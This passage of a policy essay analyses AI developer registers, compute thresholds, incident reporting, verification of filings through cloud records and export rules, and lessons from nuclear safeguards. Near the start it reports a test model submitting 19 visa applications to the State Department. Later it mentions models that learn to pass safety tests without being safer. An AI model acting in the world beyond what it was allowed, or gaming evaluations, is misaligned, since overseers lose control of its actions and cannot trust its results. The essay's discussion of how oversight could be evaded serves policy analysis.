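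The case that prompted the demand is good evidence that developers know things the government doesn't, even about the government's own systems. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, and nobody had compromised its systems, but the disclosure came about five months after the first application.

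A 72-hour deadline might not have shortened that by much. New York's deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so it never starts for incidents the developer misses. Twenty unprocessed visa applications would also fall well short of New York's definition of an incident. The October demand seems to cover such cases, so it may be the broadest incident-reporting duty in the United States, as well as the one with the weakest legal basis.

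### Which provisions carry new information?

The table sorts the facts by what a government could learn without a filing. "Private" means that only the developer reliably knows.

| Fact | Without a filing | Who collects it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and address | Public | New York, China | New York: by 1 January 2027, then every two years; China: around the launch of a service |
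| Owners of 5% or more of a private developer | Partly private | New York | With registration |
| Whether a developer has crossed a compute threshold | Estimable | EU; New York by implication | EU: within two weeks; New York: with registration |
| A model's training compute | Estimable, often badly | EU | Within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold |
| Plans for a large training run | Private | EU, if the model is meant for the market | Before the main run, on the Commission's reading |
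| Capacity of computing clusters | Estimable | None of these laws | – |
| Who rents the computing power | Private | None of these laws | – |
| Safety policies and test summaries for released models | Public, now by law | California, New York, Illinois | At or before release |
| Security assessment of a public service | Private | China | Around the launch of a service |
| Risks from internal use | Private | California, New York | Usually every three months |
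| Safety incidents | Private until someone discloses them | California, New York, Illinois, EU, US government | California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours; US government: no stated deadline |
| The model itself, before release | Private | US government, by invitation | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it |

Most of the new information comes from the summaries of internal risk, the incident reports and the European notice. The summaries and incident reports don't need a register, and California's law collects them without one. The European notice is closest to what advocates of a training registry wanted, but it contains little more than a compute estimate and may not cover models that stay inside the company. The 2024 federal proposal would also have covered computing clusters, which no law in the table does.

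The largest remaining gap in the United States is advance notice. From January 2027, a developer will have to report to at least three states, but none of the provisions described here will require it to tell any American government that it plans a large training run. New York might be able to change this without passing another statute. Section 1428 already lets the office decide what else the registration statement must contain. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the office may also consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. If the office added a question about runs planned for the next six months, New York would collect the information that the 2024 federal rule was meant to collect.

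## Does a compute threshold pick out the models a government needs to know about?

Even if New York asked about planned training runs, it would hear only from large companies with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. If a developer can build a dangerous model without a very large training run, a register based on compute will list some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

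Hooker (2024), who led a research group at the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known version of this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody is good at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. She also noted that no model then in use met the American threshold, so the rule rested on a belief about future models. *The Limits of Thresholds*, Cohere's summary of her essay for policymakers, recommends thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

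The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised this objection with the Commerce Department in its response to the 2024 reporting rule, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. The think tank accepts that data on the industry would help the government, but argues that a model's performance should decide whether its developer reports, because a model trained with less compute could perform better and be far more dangerous than a larger one. It gives no example of such a model and cites Hooker's essay for the general point, so its comments add a policy demand more than new evidence.

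### How models improve without a larger initial run

After pre-training, a developer can give a model many problems and reward the attempts that succeed. This method, called reinforcement learning, produced the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that thresholds written before these models appeared would have missed them, even though the models were among the most advanced.

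Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that refinement after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. This refinement usually took about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. A model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its total compute would be at most 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still below the European threshold.

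Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a stronger one. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the American law firm Fenwick, describes a large "teacher" model and a smaller "student" that becomes nearly as capable with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Invented figures show why this is plausible. A teacher that uses 10¹² parameters for each token and trains on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating 10¹² tokens of training data with it takes another 2 × 10²⁴, and training a student with 10¹¹ parameters on that data takes 6 × 10²³. Even if the student's total includes the compute used to generate the data, as the European Commission's method requires for private synthetic data, it comes to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the 10²⁵ threshold.

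The Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk because, as Fenwick notes, the AI Act also allows it to rely on benchmarks and other technical evidence. But the Commission would first have to know the student existed. If another company had trained the student from the teacher's outputs, the teacher's developer might have no reason to mention the student in a filing.

The third route is to let a finished model do more computation for each task, for example by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with pre-training. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

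effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra computation at use

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does 10,000 times the usual computation on a task. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The research he draws on puts the multiplier, 0.7 here, between 0.5 and 1, and even 0.5 would bring the model up to the American threshold. However, that research described the trade-off "on the current margins", so applying it to a factor of 10,000 is speculative.

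This is also limited in practice, because each answer would cost thousands of times as much and a user would reserve it for a few important tasks. Ord also said that with many techniques, further computation eventually stops helping until researchers find better ways to use it, though he thought they were finding these quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

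*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's law, Biden's order and Britain's emerging rules, and found that none imposed an obligation based on computation at the time of use. Including it in the threshold would be awkward for a register, because a developer can't report before release how each user will use a model. Ord explains that current thresholds are meant to separate potentially dangerous models from safe ones, whereas the new one would also depend on what each user did with a model.

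*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the shift away from ever larger pre-training runs undermines the AI Act's ways of identifying powerful AI. It also points out that the Act's systemic-risk rules cover "models" and not "systems". A system might combine several models with other software and be much more capable than any of its parts. The paper still presents the Act as a promising step.

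Some of this extra computation would eventually count towards a threshold. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing 25,000 games against itself with a long search before each move. Its developers then trained the underlying model to predict the results of the search, which made its first guesses stronger, and repeated the process. If the developer of a language model did the same, the Commission's method would count the computation used to generate the private training data. A developer trying to stay under the threshold would do better to imitate somebody else's model.

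### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator needs a measure it can use before the model exists. A developer can estimate training compute in advance and calculate it easily, and a cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small companies. Tests of a model's abilities track danger better, but nobody can run them until the model has been trained.

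They would therefore use the threshold only to decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models more closely. The results of those examinations, not the amount of compute, would determine what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute and examinations the same roles and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

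Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of pointless tests and could ruin start-ups. It also responds to Hooker's point that the American threshold was above every model in use, arguing that this was not a defect because the threshold was meant to catch abilities that models did not yet have.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a badly placed registration threshold does little harm, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that a register would include harmless models, but a much weaker one to the complaint that it would miss dangerous models, because an official who trusted the register might stop looking for them.

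Still, a rough filter can provide information that an accurate test can't, because it applies earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that governments used to learn of advanced new models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. Even an accurate test at release would leave officials just as unaware of models still in training.

### The evidence of 2026

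Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later refinement took so little compute, but their figures are out of date because they predate reasoning models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after this year's incidents. She doesn't say how much compute reinforcement learning uses, but a government would want to know about a training stage that companies slow down for safety reasons, so the EU and New York are right to count later rounds of training.

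The compute threshold has worked reasonably well at the top of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were behind the best-known incidents of 2026, are the two companies the trade press expected to have to register in New York. The companies keep their training compute secret, so this doesn't prove that each model involved exceeded 10²⁶ operations. In R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), one interviewee says small models can't yet find security flaws independently. If that is still true, the most dangerous models in cyberspace are large.

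Critics of compute thresholds also have good evidence. The small open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B roughly matches the far larger Grok 4 on several benchmarks. Anthropic's Fable 5 may be a better example for a regulator. It is a restricted version of Mythos 5, so the two probably took similar amounts of compute to train, and a register that recorded only compute could hardly distinguish them. The same goes for the "helpful-only" versions that companies use internally.

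Both sides can accept all of this, but they disagree about how many dangerous models will come from below the threshold, and how soon. Heim and Koessler admit that it isn't obvious which way a threshold should move. More efficient training methods are a reason to lower it, since developers will get the same abilities from less compute. But the number of models above any fixed level is growing, as Kumar and Manning forecast, and if most turn out to be harmless, that is a reason to raise the threshold.

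### Size and spending

A law can select companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours this approach because companies may soon update their models continually, which would make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A company would stay on the register however it trained its models, and the government could ask about all of them, including small ones and imitations.

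A revenue threshold is easy to check but leaves out developers with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence. A spending threshold would include them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The report warns that any threshold tends to centre on what can be measured, even where the risk can't be measured. A cost threshold has this weakness, because a company that cheaply imitates a stronger model would fall below it.

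Spending and compute tests also overlap heavily. At the prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed for MiniMax, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $250 million, or $120 million at the cheapest. A company that completed such a run within a year would therefore also meet a $100 million spending test. A spending test would add most if companies had to file when they met either condition, because the registry would then include developers that spread their money over many smaller runs.

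### Test results

The federal government's voluntary review already uses the kind of trigger that the Center for Data Innovation wanted, because it selects models by their scores on classified cyber tests. A small model that learned to hack by imitating a larger one would be covered if it scored high enough, and officials would learn of an ability that they could not infer from its training compute.

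But they would learn this only once there was a model to test, and only for the abilities tested. A model could be poor at hacking and still be dangerous in biology. The result would also depend on how much computation the testers allowed for each task, so Ord's problem applies here too. Cotra warns that, in tests of whether models behave safely, it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or merely taught it to do well on the test.

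A secret test is also hard for developers to plan around. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics group has sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Keeping a hacking test's questions secret can make sense, but a company that doesn't know the passing score can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered. With a compute threshold, it can work this out before training.

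### How companies use AI to build AI

A framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would give the federal government a different kind of information, about AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026). ARI had published a detailed scheme in August.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes confidential quarterly filings, plus another within four business days whenever a company discovers a major change in how far AI has automated its research. ARI based the proposal on the regular and urgent reports that listed companies file for investors. The extra filing matters because models now change quickly. According to one count cited by R&D World, the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026.

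Companies would have to report the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work in each of four research areas. ARI prefers this figure because an examiner can audit it, and would accept companies' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaces, only as a supplement. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output people review. They would have to say whether reviewers have the time and information to understand that output and can step in before others build on it.

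ARI gives three reasons for singling out AI research. Automation could speed up progress in every dangerous field, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and governments need evidence on whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway progress or stall. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *When AI Builds AI* that such evidence came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that the early transparency laws did not focus on it. IFP, a think tank, also wants Congress to require companies to be more open about how they manage the risks of automated research.

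Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* shows what these filings might contain. It covers AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents and the use of compute. 吕 (2026) reports the main figures in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that people set the goal and checked the result while Claude did most of the work. About 30,000 agents were running at any time, and monitors blocked about 0.002% of their more than one billion decisions in August, or at least 20,000.

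No compute threshold would have revealed that change, because a training register could have recorded every large run at Anthropic between February and August without showing that the company was handing over a quarter of its research to AI. However, Anthropic concedes that the line between leading and assisting is subjective, and that companies would need a common method before anyone could compare their results. ARI's figure for computing power should be easier to standardise.

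ARI still relies on compute to decide who files. Its scheme covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent $100 million on training in the past year. Because both conditions must be met, a company that had just begun its first run of that size might not have to file until it had spent $100 million. ARI calls compute an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to revise the threshold regularly, then replace it with one based on capabilities.

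Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, go further and propose that each company account for all the computing power it uses. The company would log every job, recording its chip-hours and whether it was for research, monitoring or serving customers, and publish the totals. These would include reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and heavy computation when a model is used, so officials wouldn't need to decide which of them belonged to a particular training run. Officials could not tell from the totals alone what any model could do.

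### What each trigger would reveal

| Basis for filing | Earliest useful moment | What the government would learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the main run | Plans for very large runs, and who has them | Capable models made by imitation or heavy computation at use |
| Revenue | Once products sell | Which commercial developers to question | Developers without products |
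| Spending on training | During development | Well-funded developers, with or without products | Cheap imitators |
| Test results | Once a model exists | Whether it has the abilities tested | Future runs, other abilities, models nobody submits |
| Change in research automation | Within days of its discovery | How much AI is speeding up development, and how closely people check it | Individual training runs, companies outside the scheme |

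Compute is the best trigger for requiring advance notice of a large training run, the most obvious gap in American law. It is a poor guide to danger, but a law that uses it as a trigger can require other information too. A company that had to register because of one enormous run could also be required to report test results for its smaller models and the share of its research done by AI. An imitator that never did a large run would still not have to register, and officials would have to find its model by testing those already on the market.

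## Can a developer's own filing be believed, and would a register expose those who do not file?

Developers write their own register entries, whatever test requires them to register. A sceptic can object that honest companies will report what governments mostly know already, while companies with something to hide will file nothing or something false.

Honest companies can add more than the objection implies, since their training plans and unpublished test results are private too. The point about dishonest companies is harder to answer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) warns that companies' own reports may be unreliable because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. It also found that neither Biden's executive order nor the draft AI Act had developed practical ways to catch violations, such as random spot checks.

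A company can also mislead officials without writing anything untrue. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power, gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in a Norwegian data centre. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's contract was with Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American share offering did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. If a register had asked only for the customer's name, Nscale could have truthfully answered "Spring". If it had asked for the customer's ultimate parent company, Nscale would have had to name ByteDance or lie.

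### When a missing entry becomes a clue

A register can still help officials find companies that don't file, because they can compare it with outside evidence such as satellite images. Suppose the images show a building with enough cooling for 100 MW of computers. Without a register, officials have no particular reason to ask about it, because it is one of many unexplained data centres. If owners must declare their large clusters, officials can match each declaration to a building and investigate the buildings that have no declaration.

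How suspicious a missing entry is depends on how many honest owners also fail to file. Suppose that 2% of large sites belong to someone who is hiding a training run, that 90% of these evaders don't file, and that 5% of honest owners forget to. (All three figures are invented.) Then, for a site that is missing from the register:

odds of evasion = prior odds × (share of evaders not filing ÷ share of honest owners not filing)

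= (2 ÷ 98) × (90 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.37

This is a probability of about 27%, up from 2% before officials checked the register. It would justify a letter or a visit, but not an accusation, since nearly three in four of the missing sites would have an innocent explanation.

If 30% of honest owners failed to file, perhaps because the law was new or the threshold confusing, the probability that a missing site belonged to an evader would be only 6%. False filings would also make a missing entry weaker evidence of evasion. If 60% of evaders filed a false entry and the rest filed nothing, the probability would be 14%, and officials would wrongly rule out most of the evaders.

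Something similar has already happened with a permit application. In the spring of 2025, while xAI's application to run 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre was still pending, aerial photographs showed 35 at the site. Comparing the photographs with the application showed that something was wrong, which neither could have shown alone.

Officials could also compare declarations with chip sales, without finding any data centres. Epoch AI has traced most of the world's leading AI chips to the companies that own them. If a company had bought 500,000 chips and declared clusters containing 350,000, officials could ask where the other 150,000 were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records in this way to find hidden data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips.

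However, the state, European and Chinese laws that now make AI companies register or report do not require a list of clusters. The European Commission can make a narrower comparison between the notifications it has received and the models on sale.

A false entry is harder to catch than a missing one, because an outside estimate can disprove a filing only if the lie is bigger than the estimate's error. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, so they could expose an owner that declared half of a site's true power. Training compute is much easier to misstate without being caught. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could report 9 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. Even Epoch AI's most confident category of compute estimates couldn't prove that filing wrong, because it allows for an error of a factor of three.

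A list of declared training runs is also less useful for this purpose than a list of sites. If OpenAI truthfully declared final runs that took up a tenth of the computing time at Stargate Abilene over 90 days, the remaining time would be enough for about 42 more runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that time would probably go to experiments and serving customers, so officials couldn't treat undeclared time as a sign of a hidden run. They would need a record of everything the machines did, like the log of all computing jobs that Dean and Larsen propose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations. Officials should be suspicious of such a claim, because the same money would pay for roughly four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

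*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching public models to records of training runs. Data centres would use chips with secure devices that can produce verifiable records of the chips' work, including the compute, data and number of parameters in each training run. If every public model matched a recorded run, outsiders could infer that none of them came from an unrecorded one. The paper also infers that a significant unrecorded run would then be unlikely. This second inference holds only if developers release what they train, because a company that kept its best model for internal use would pass the check. The paper acknowledges that the devices can't reveal anything about data centres that don't have them.

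### Small sites, rented computers and foreign developers

Officials can't notice that a site is missing from the register if they don't know it exists. The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is about 10 MW. Running at 30% of its 8-bit speed, a site of that size would take about 20 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and more than six months to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶, so a single hidden site is a more serious problem for the European threshold. But developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as a difficulty for finding undeclared computing.

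The register could be complete and still not reveal a developer that rents its computers. Nscale could have declared its Norwegian data centre fully and accurately, and officials would have matched the entry to the building without learning about ByteDance. Satellites would not have helped either, because 2,000 B200s need about 4 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's conversion factors and would be hard to spot even in a building of their own.

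A missing entry also means nothing if the law never required one. Huawei's campus at Horinger would not appear in an American register, even if Huawei were completely honest. For foreign developers that rent their machines, the best source is often the company they rent from.

### What cloud companies' records can show

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies check on their largest AI customers for the government, much as banks report suspicious transactions. They interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that most of the necessary records already existed, because the companies need them for billing and to keep their machines running.

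| Record | Does the cloud company have it? | What it can help establish | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips rented, and for how long | Yes | The amount of computing, and roughly what type | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and network traffic of the cluster | Yes | The type and amount of computing | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
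| Activity of individual machines | Sometimes | The type and amount of computing | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | No, by design | Exactly what the customer ran | – |

The billing records are the most valuable because the customer can't easily change them and the cloud company has a commercial reason to get them right. Suppose they show that a customer rented 16,000 H100s for 30 days. At the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the customer could have performed at most:

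16,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the usual 30 to 50% of peak speed, the likely total is between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or up to twice that if the customer used 8-bit numbers. If the customer had filed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that took up the whole month, officials would have good grounds to question it.

The bill doesn't show whether the customer did one large training run, several small ones or no training at all. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could usually tell from the pattern of activity. In 2024 they expected a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little contact with the internet. They cite a study in which a program learned to identify which of ten types of model an AI job involved, with 95% accuracy, using technical data from more than 3,000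 jobs.

That result may not carry over to commercial data centres. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers studying this mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable training runs and the program misclassified 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten real runs and about 50 other jobs. Cloud companies would need to check before reporting anyone, for instance by asking the customer what the job was for. The paper also predates the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model alternates between producing answers and learning from them, so training may now be harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

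Cloud companies can't currently check the finer details of a filing, such as what data a model was trained on, without looking at the customer's confidential code or data. But Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could refuse to provide enough computing power for a reportable run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. This would make it hard for a developer that depends on rented machines to train a very large model without filing.

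The main weakness of checking developers' filings against cloud companies' records is that several of the largest developers own their machines. At Stargate Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so Oracle's records can be used to check OpenAI's filing. Google owns its site in Omaha and, as far as outsiders can tell, uses it for its own AI work, so the same company would produce both the cloud records and the developer's filing. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use too, which would close a loophole, but the records would still come from the developer. If a developer uses several cloud companies, each company's records would also be incomplete unless someone combined them.

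### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, American export controls largely did not cover rented computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips without a licence could therefore rent them in a third country without anyone having to tell the US government.

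The Bureau of Industry and Security began to ask about remote users in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on exporting certain chips to China. According to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must list the remote users they expect the chips to have who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent company is based in one of them. The list gives the government names it could not get from satellites, but it covers only the users an exporter expects.

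A much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It applies to data centres that provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who exports advanced chips knowing they will go to such a data centre needs a licence. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must apply for one. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

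The threshold is low. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across all data centres that work together as one. The Bureau scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The reporting rule the Bureau proposed in 2024 would have covered only clusters more than a hundred times as large. At 30% of their 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about seven years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a Chinese developer could hardly rent enough computing power for a run of that size from one supplier without crossing the threshold.

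ByteDance's 2,000 B200s exceed the threshold more than sixfold. If the contract with Spring is still running, Nscale would probably have to apply for a licence, and it couldn't treat Spring as merely a Singaporean customer. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. It guards against misleading answers better than a form that only the developer fills in, because a supplier that knowingly ignored the parent company would be breaking the law.

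The rule has an exception that could be hard to police. Data centres don't need a licence to run "commercial recommender systems", such as those social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance might say it wanted the chips for TikTok's feed, which is a recommender system, but the same chips could also train a language model. To check the claim, the data centre or the Bureau would need to know what kind of work the machines were doing. Heim and colleagues hoped to solve this problem with activity records.

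The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round export restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The rule was not designed as a register, but officials will learn about some foreign customers from licence applications. Customers from countries such as Britain or India won't appear in them. Nor, it seems, will a Chinese company that rents machines in Texas, because the new restrictions concern chips in overseas data centres. Heim and colleagues describe an earlier plan that would have covered that case. American cloud companies would have identified all their foreign customers and reported any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted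 to extend the plan to American customers.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency has decades of experience with declarations that may be false. Countries without nuclear weapons declare what nuclear material they have, and the agency checks that they use it only for peaceful purposes.

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the material and sites that countries declared. Iraq declared its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors visited regularly without finding serious problems. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover. Iraq's declaration had been more reassuring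 than it should have been because what it did include was largely accurate.

The agency's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on nuclear fuel, every building on a nuclear site, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. The agency also compares the declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific publications. A longer declaration helps even if the country is dishonest, because it contains more statements about buildings and shipments that other evidence can contradict.

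*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that this combination of methods makes cheating detectable in practice, and cites North Korea and Iran. In 1992 North Korea declared how much plutonium it had produced, but the inspectors' samples didn't match its account, and satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit them and in 1993 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors could show that something was wrong because they had a declaration to compare with the samples.

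Iran is a weaker example. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first visited it the following year. The rules Iran followed at the time required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could build most of the plant without telling anyone. An AI register that requires an entry only when a model is released has the same flaw.

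*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a similar combination of identity checks on cloud customers, tracking of important components, tamper-resistant monitoring of chips and physical audits of data centres. Some of this would transfer well to AI, since inspectors can count chips much as they count nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors could check a data centre for hidden rooms containing undeclared machines.

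A count of chips shows only how much computing a company could do. A uranium enrichment plant has few uses besides enrichment, whereas the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. A finished training run leaves no such trace on the chips, so inspectors would have to rely on records, which the operator usually keeps.

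Inspectors could test those records by repeating part of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator gives a mutually trusted data centre enough information to rerun part of a computing job. If the results match, the machines did the work that the operator declared. Ideally the trusted data centre would report only whether they matched. However, it would need the developer's code, which might be among the most sensitive information a government or company has, and both sides would have to believe that the code wouldn't leak. Rerunning a declared job also doesn't reveal jobs that the operator left out.

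Training a model can also take much less time than making a nuclear weapon. A country usually needs months or years to build an enrichment plant and produce enough material for a weapon, so inspectors who visit at a day's notice can still arrive in time. The whole Abilene campus could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A developer can also train a model over the internet on machines in another country without sending any staff there, which is impossible with uranium enrichment.

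A national government has one large advantage over the nuclear agency, which can inspect only what a country has agreed to let it see. Within its own borders, a government can pass a law requiring companies to open their data centres and hand over their bills. Abroad, it needs other governments to pass similar laws. Sastry and colleagues list evasion among the main limits of any policy based on computing power, and Heim and colleagues warn that if only some countries check cloud customers, AI developers may move their work to countries that do not.

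## Would a filing change what a government does, and is that worth the cost?

Even a truthful filing that arrives on time is worthless if officials would have done the same thing without it. Decision theory has a standard measure of this. The value of information is the amount by which a decision-maker's expected loss falls when the choice can depend on a new fact:

value of information = expected loss of the best choice made without the fact − expected loss when the choice can depend on the fact

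Expected loss is the average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### An invented example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is about to finish a dangerous model, for instance one that is very good at breaking into power grids. The government can prepare, by fixing weak software and putting experts on call, at a cost of 10. If the model comes, it does 100 units of damage when the government is unprepared and 30 when it is prepared. (All these figures are invented, and the units don't matter.)

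Preparing costs 10 and saves 70 if the model comes, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the model coming is above one in seven, or about 14%. A government that knows only that this probability is 20% should therefore always prepare.

| Source of information | Best policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always prepare | 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 |
| The press, which reveals three quarters of dangerous models and raises no false alarms | Prepare only after a press report | 0.15 × (10 + 30) + 0.05 × 100 = 11 |
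| Complete filings | Prepare only when a dangerous model is coming | 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 8 |

In the second row, the probability of a dangerous model falls to about 6% when the press reports nothing (0.05 ÷ 0.85). Preparing is then no longer worthwhile, so the government is unprepared for a dangerous model in 5 cases out of 100.

Complete filings are worth 16 − 8 = 8 to a government with no other source, but only 11 − 8 = 3 to one that already follows press coverage. This illustrates the sceptics' argument that most of the value of filings is already available from public sources. The remaining 3 comes entirely from models that the press misses. If the developers of those models don't file either, the register adds nothing, no matter how carefully other developers file.

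The register also adds nothing if filings arrive too late for the government to prepare. If they arrive only in time for a rushed effort that limits the damage to 65 instead of 30, they are worth 1.25.

A notice of a training run also doesn't reveal whether the model will be dangerous. Suppose that in 100 cases the filings include the 5 dangerous models that the press missed, and also 20 harmless ones whose filings look the same. The government should still prepare for all 25, but the wasted effort reduces the value of the filings from 3 to 1. With 30 harmless models, the value falls to zero. A register therefore needs to either list few models or include some information about what each one is likely to be able to do.

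### What officials could do with early notice

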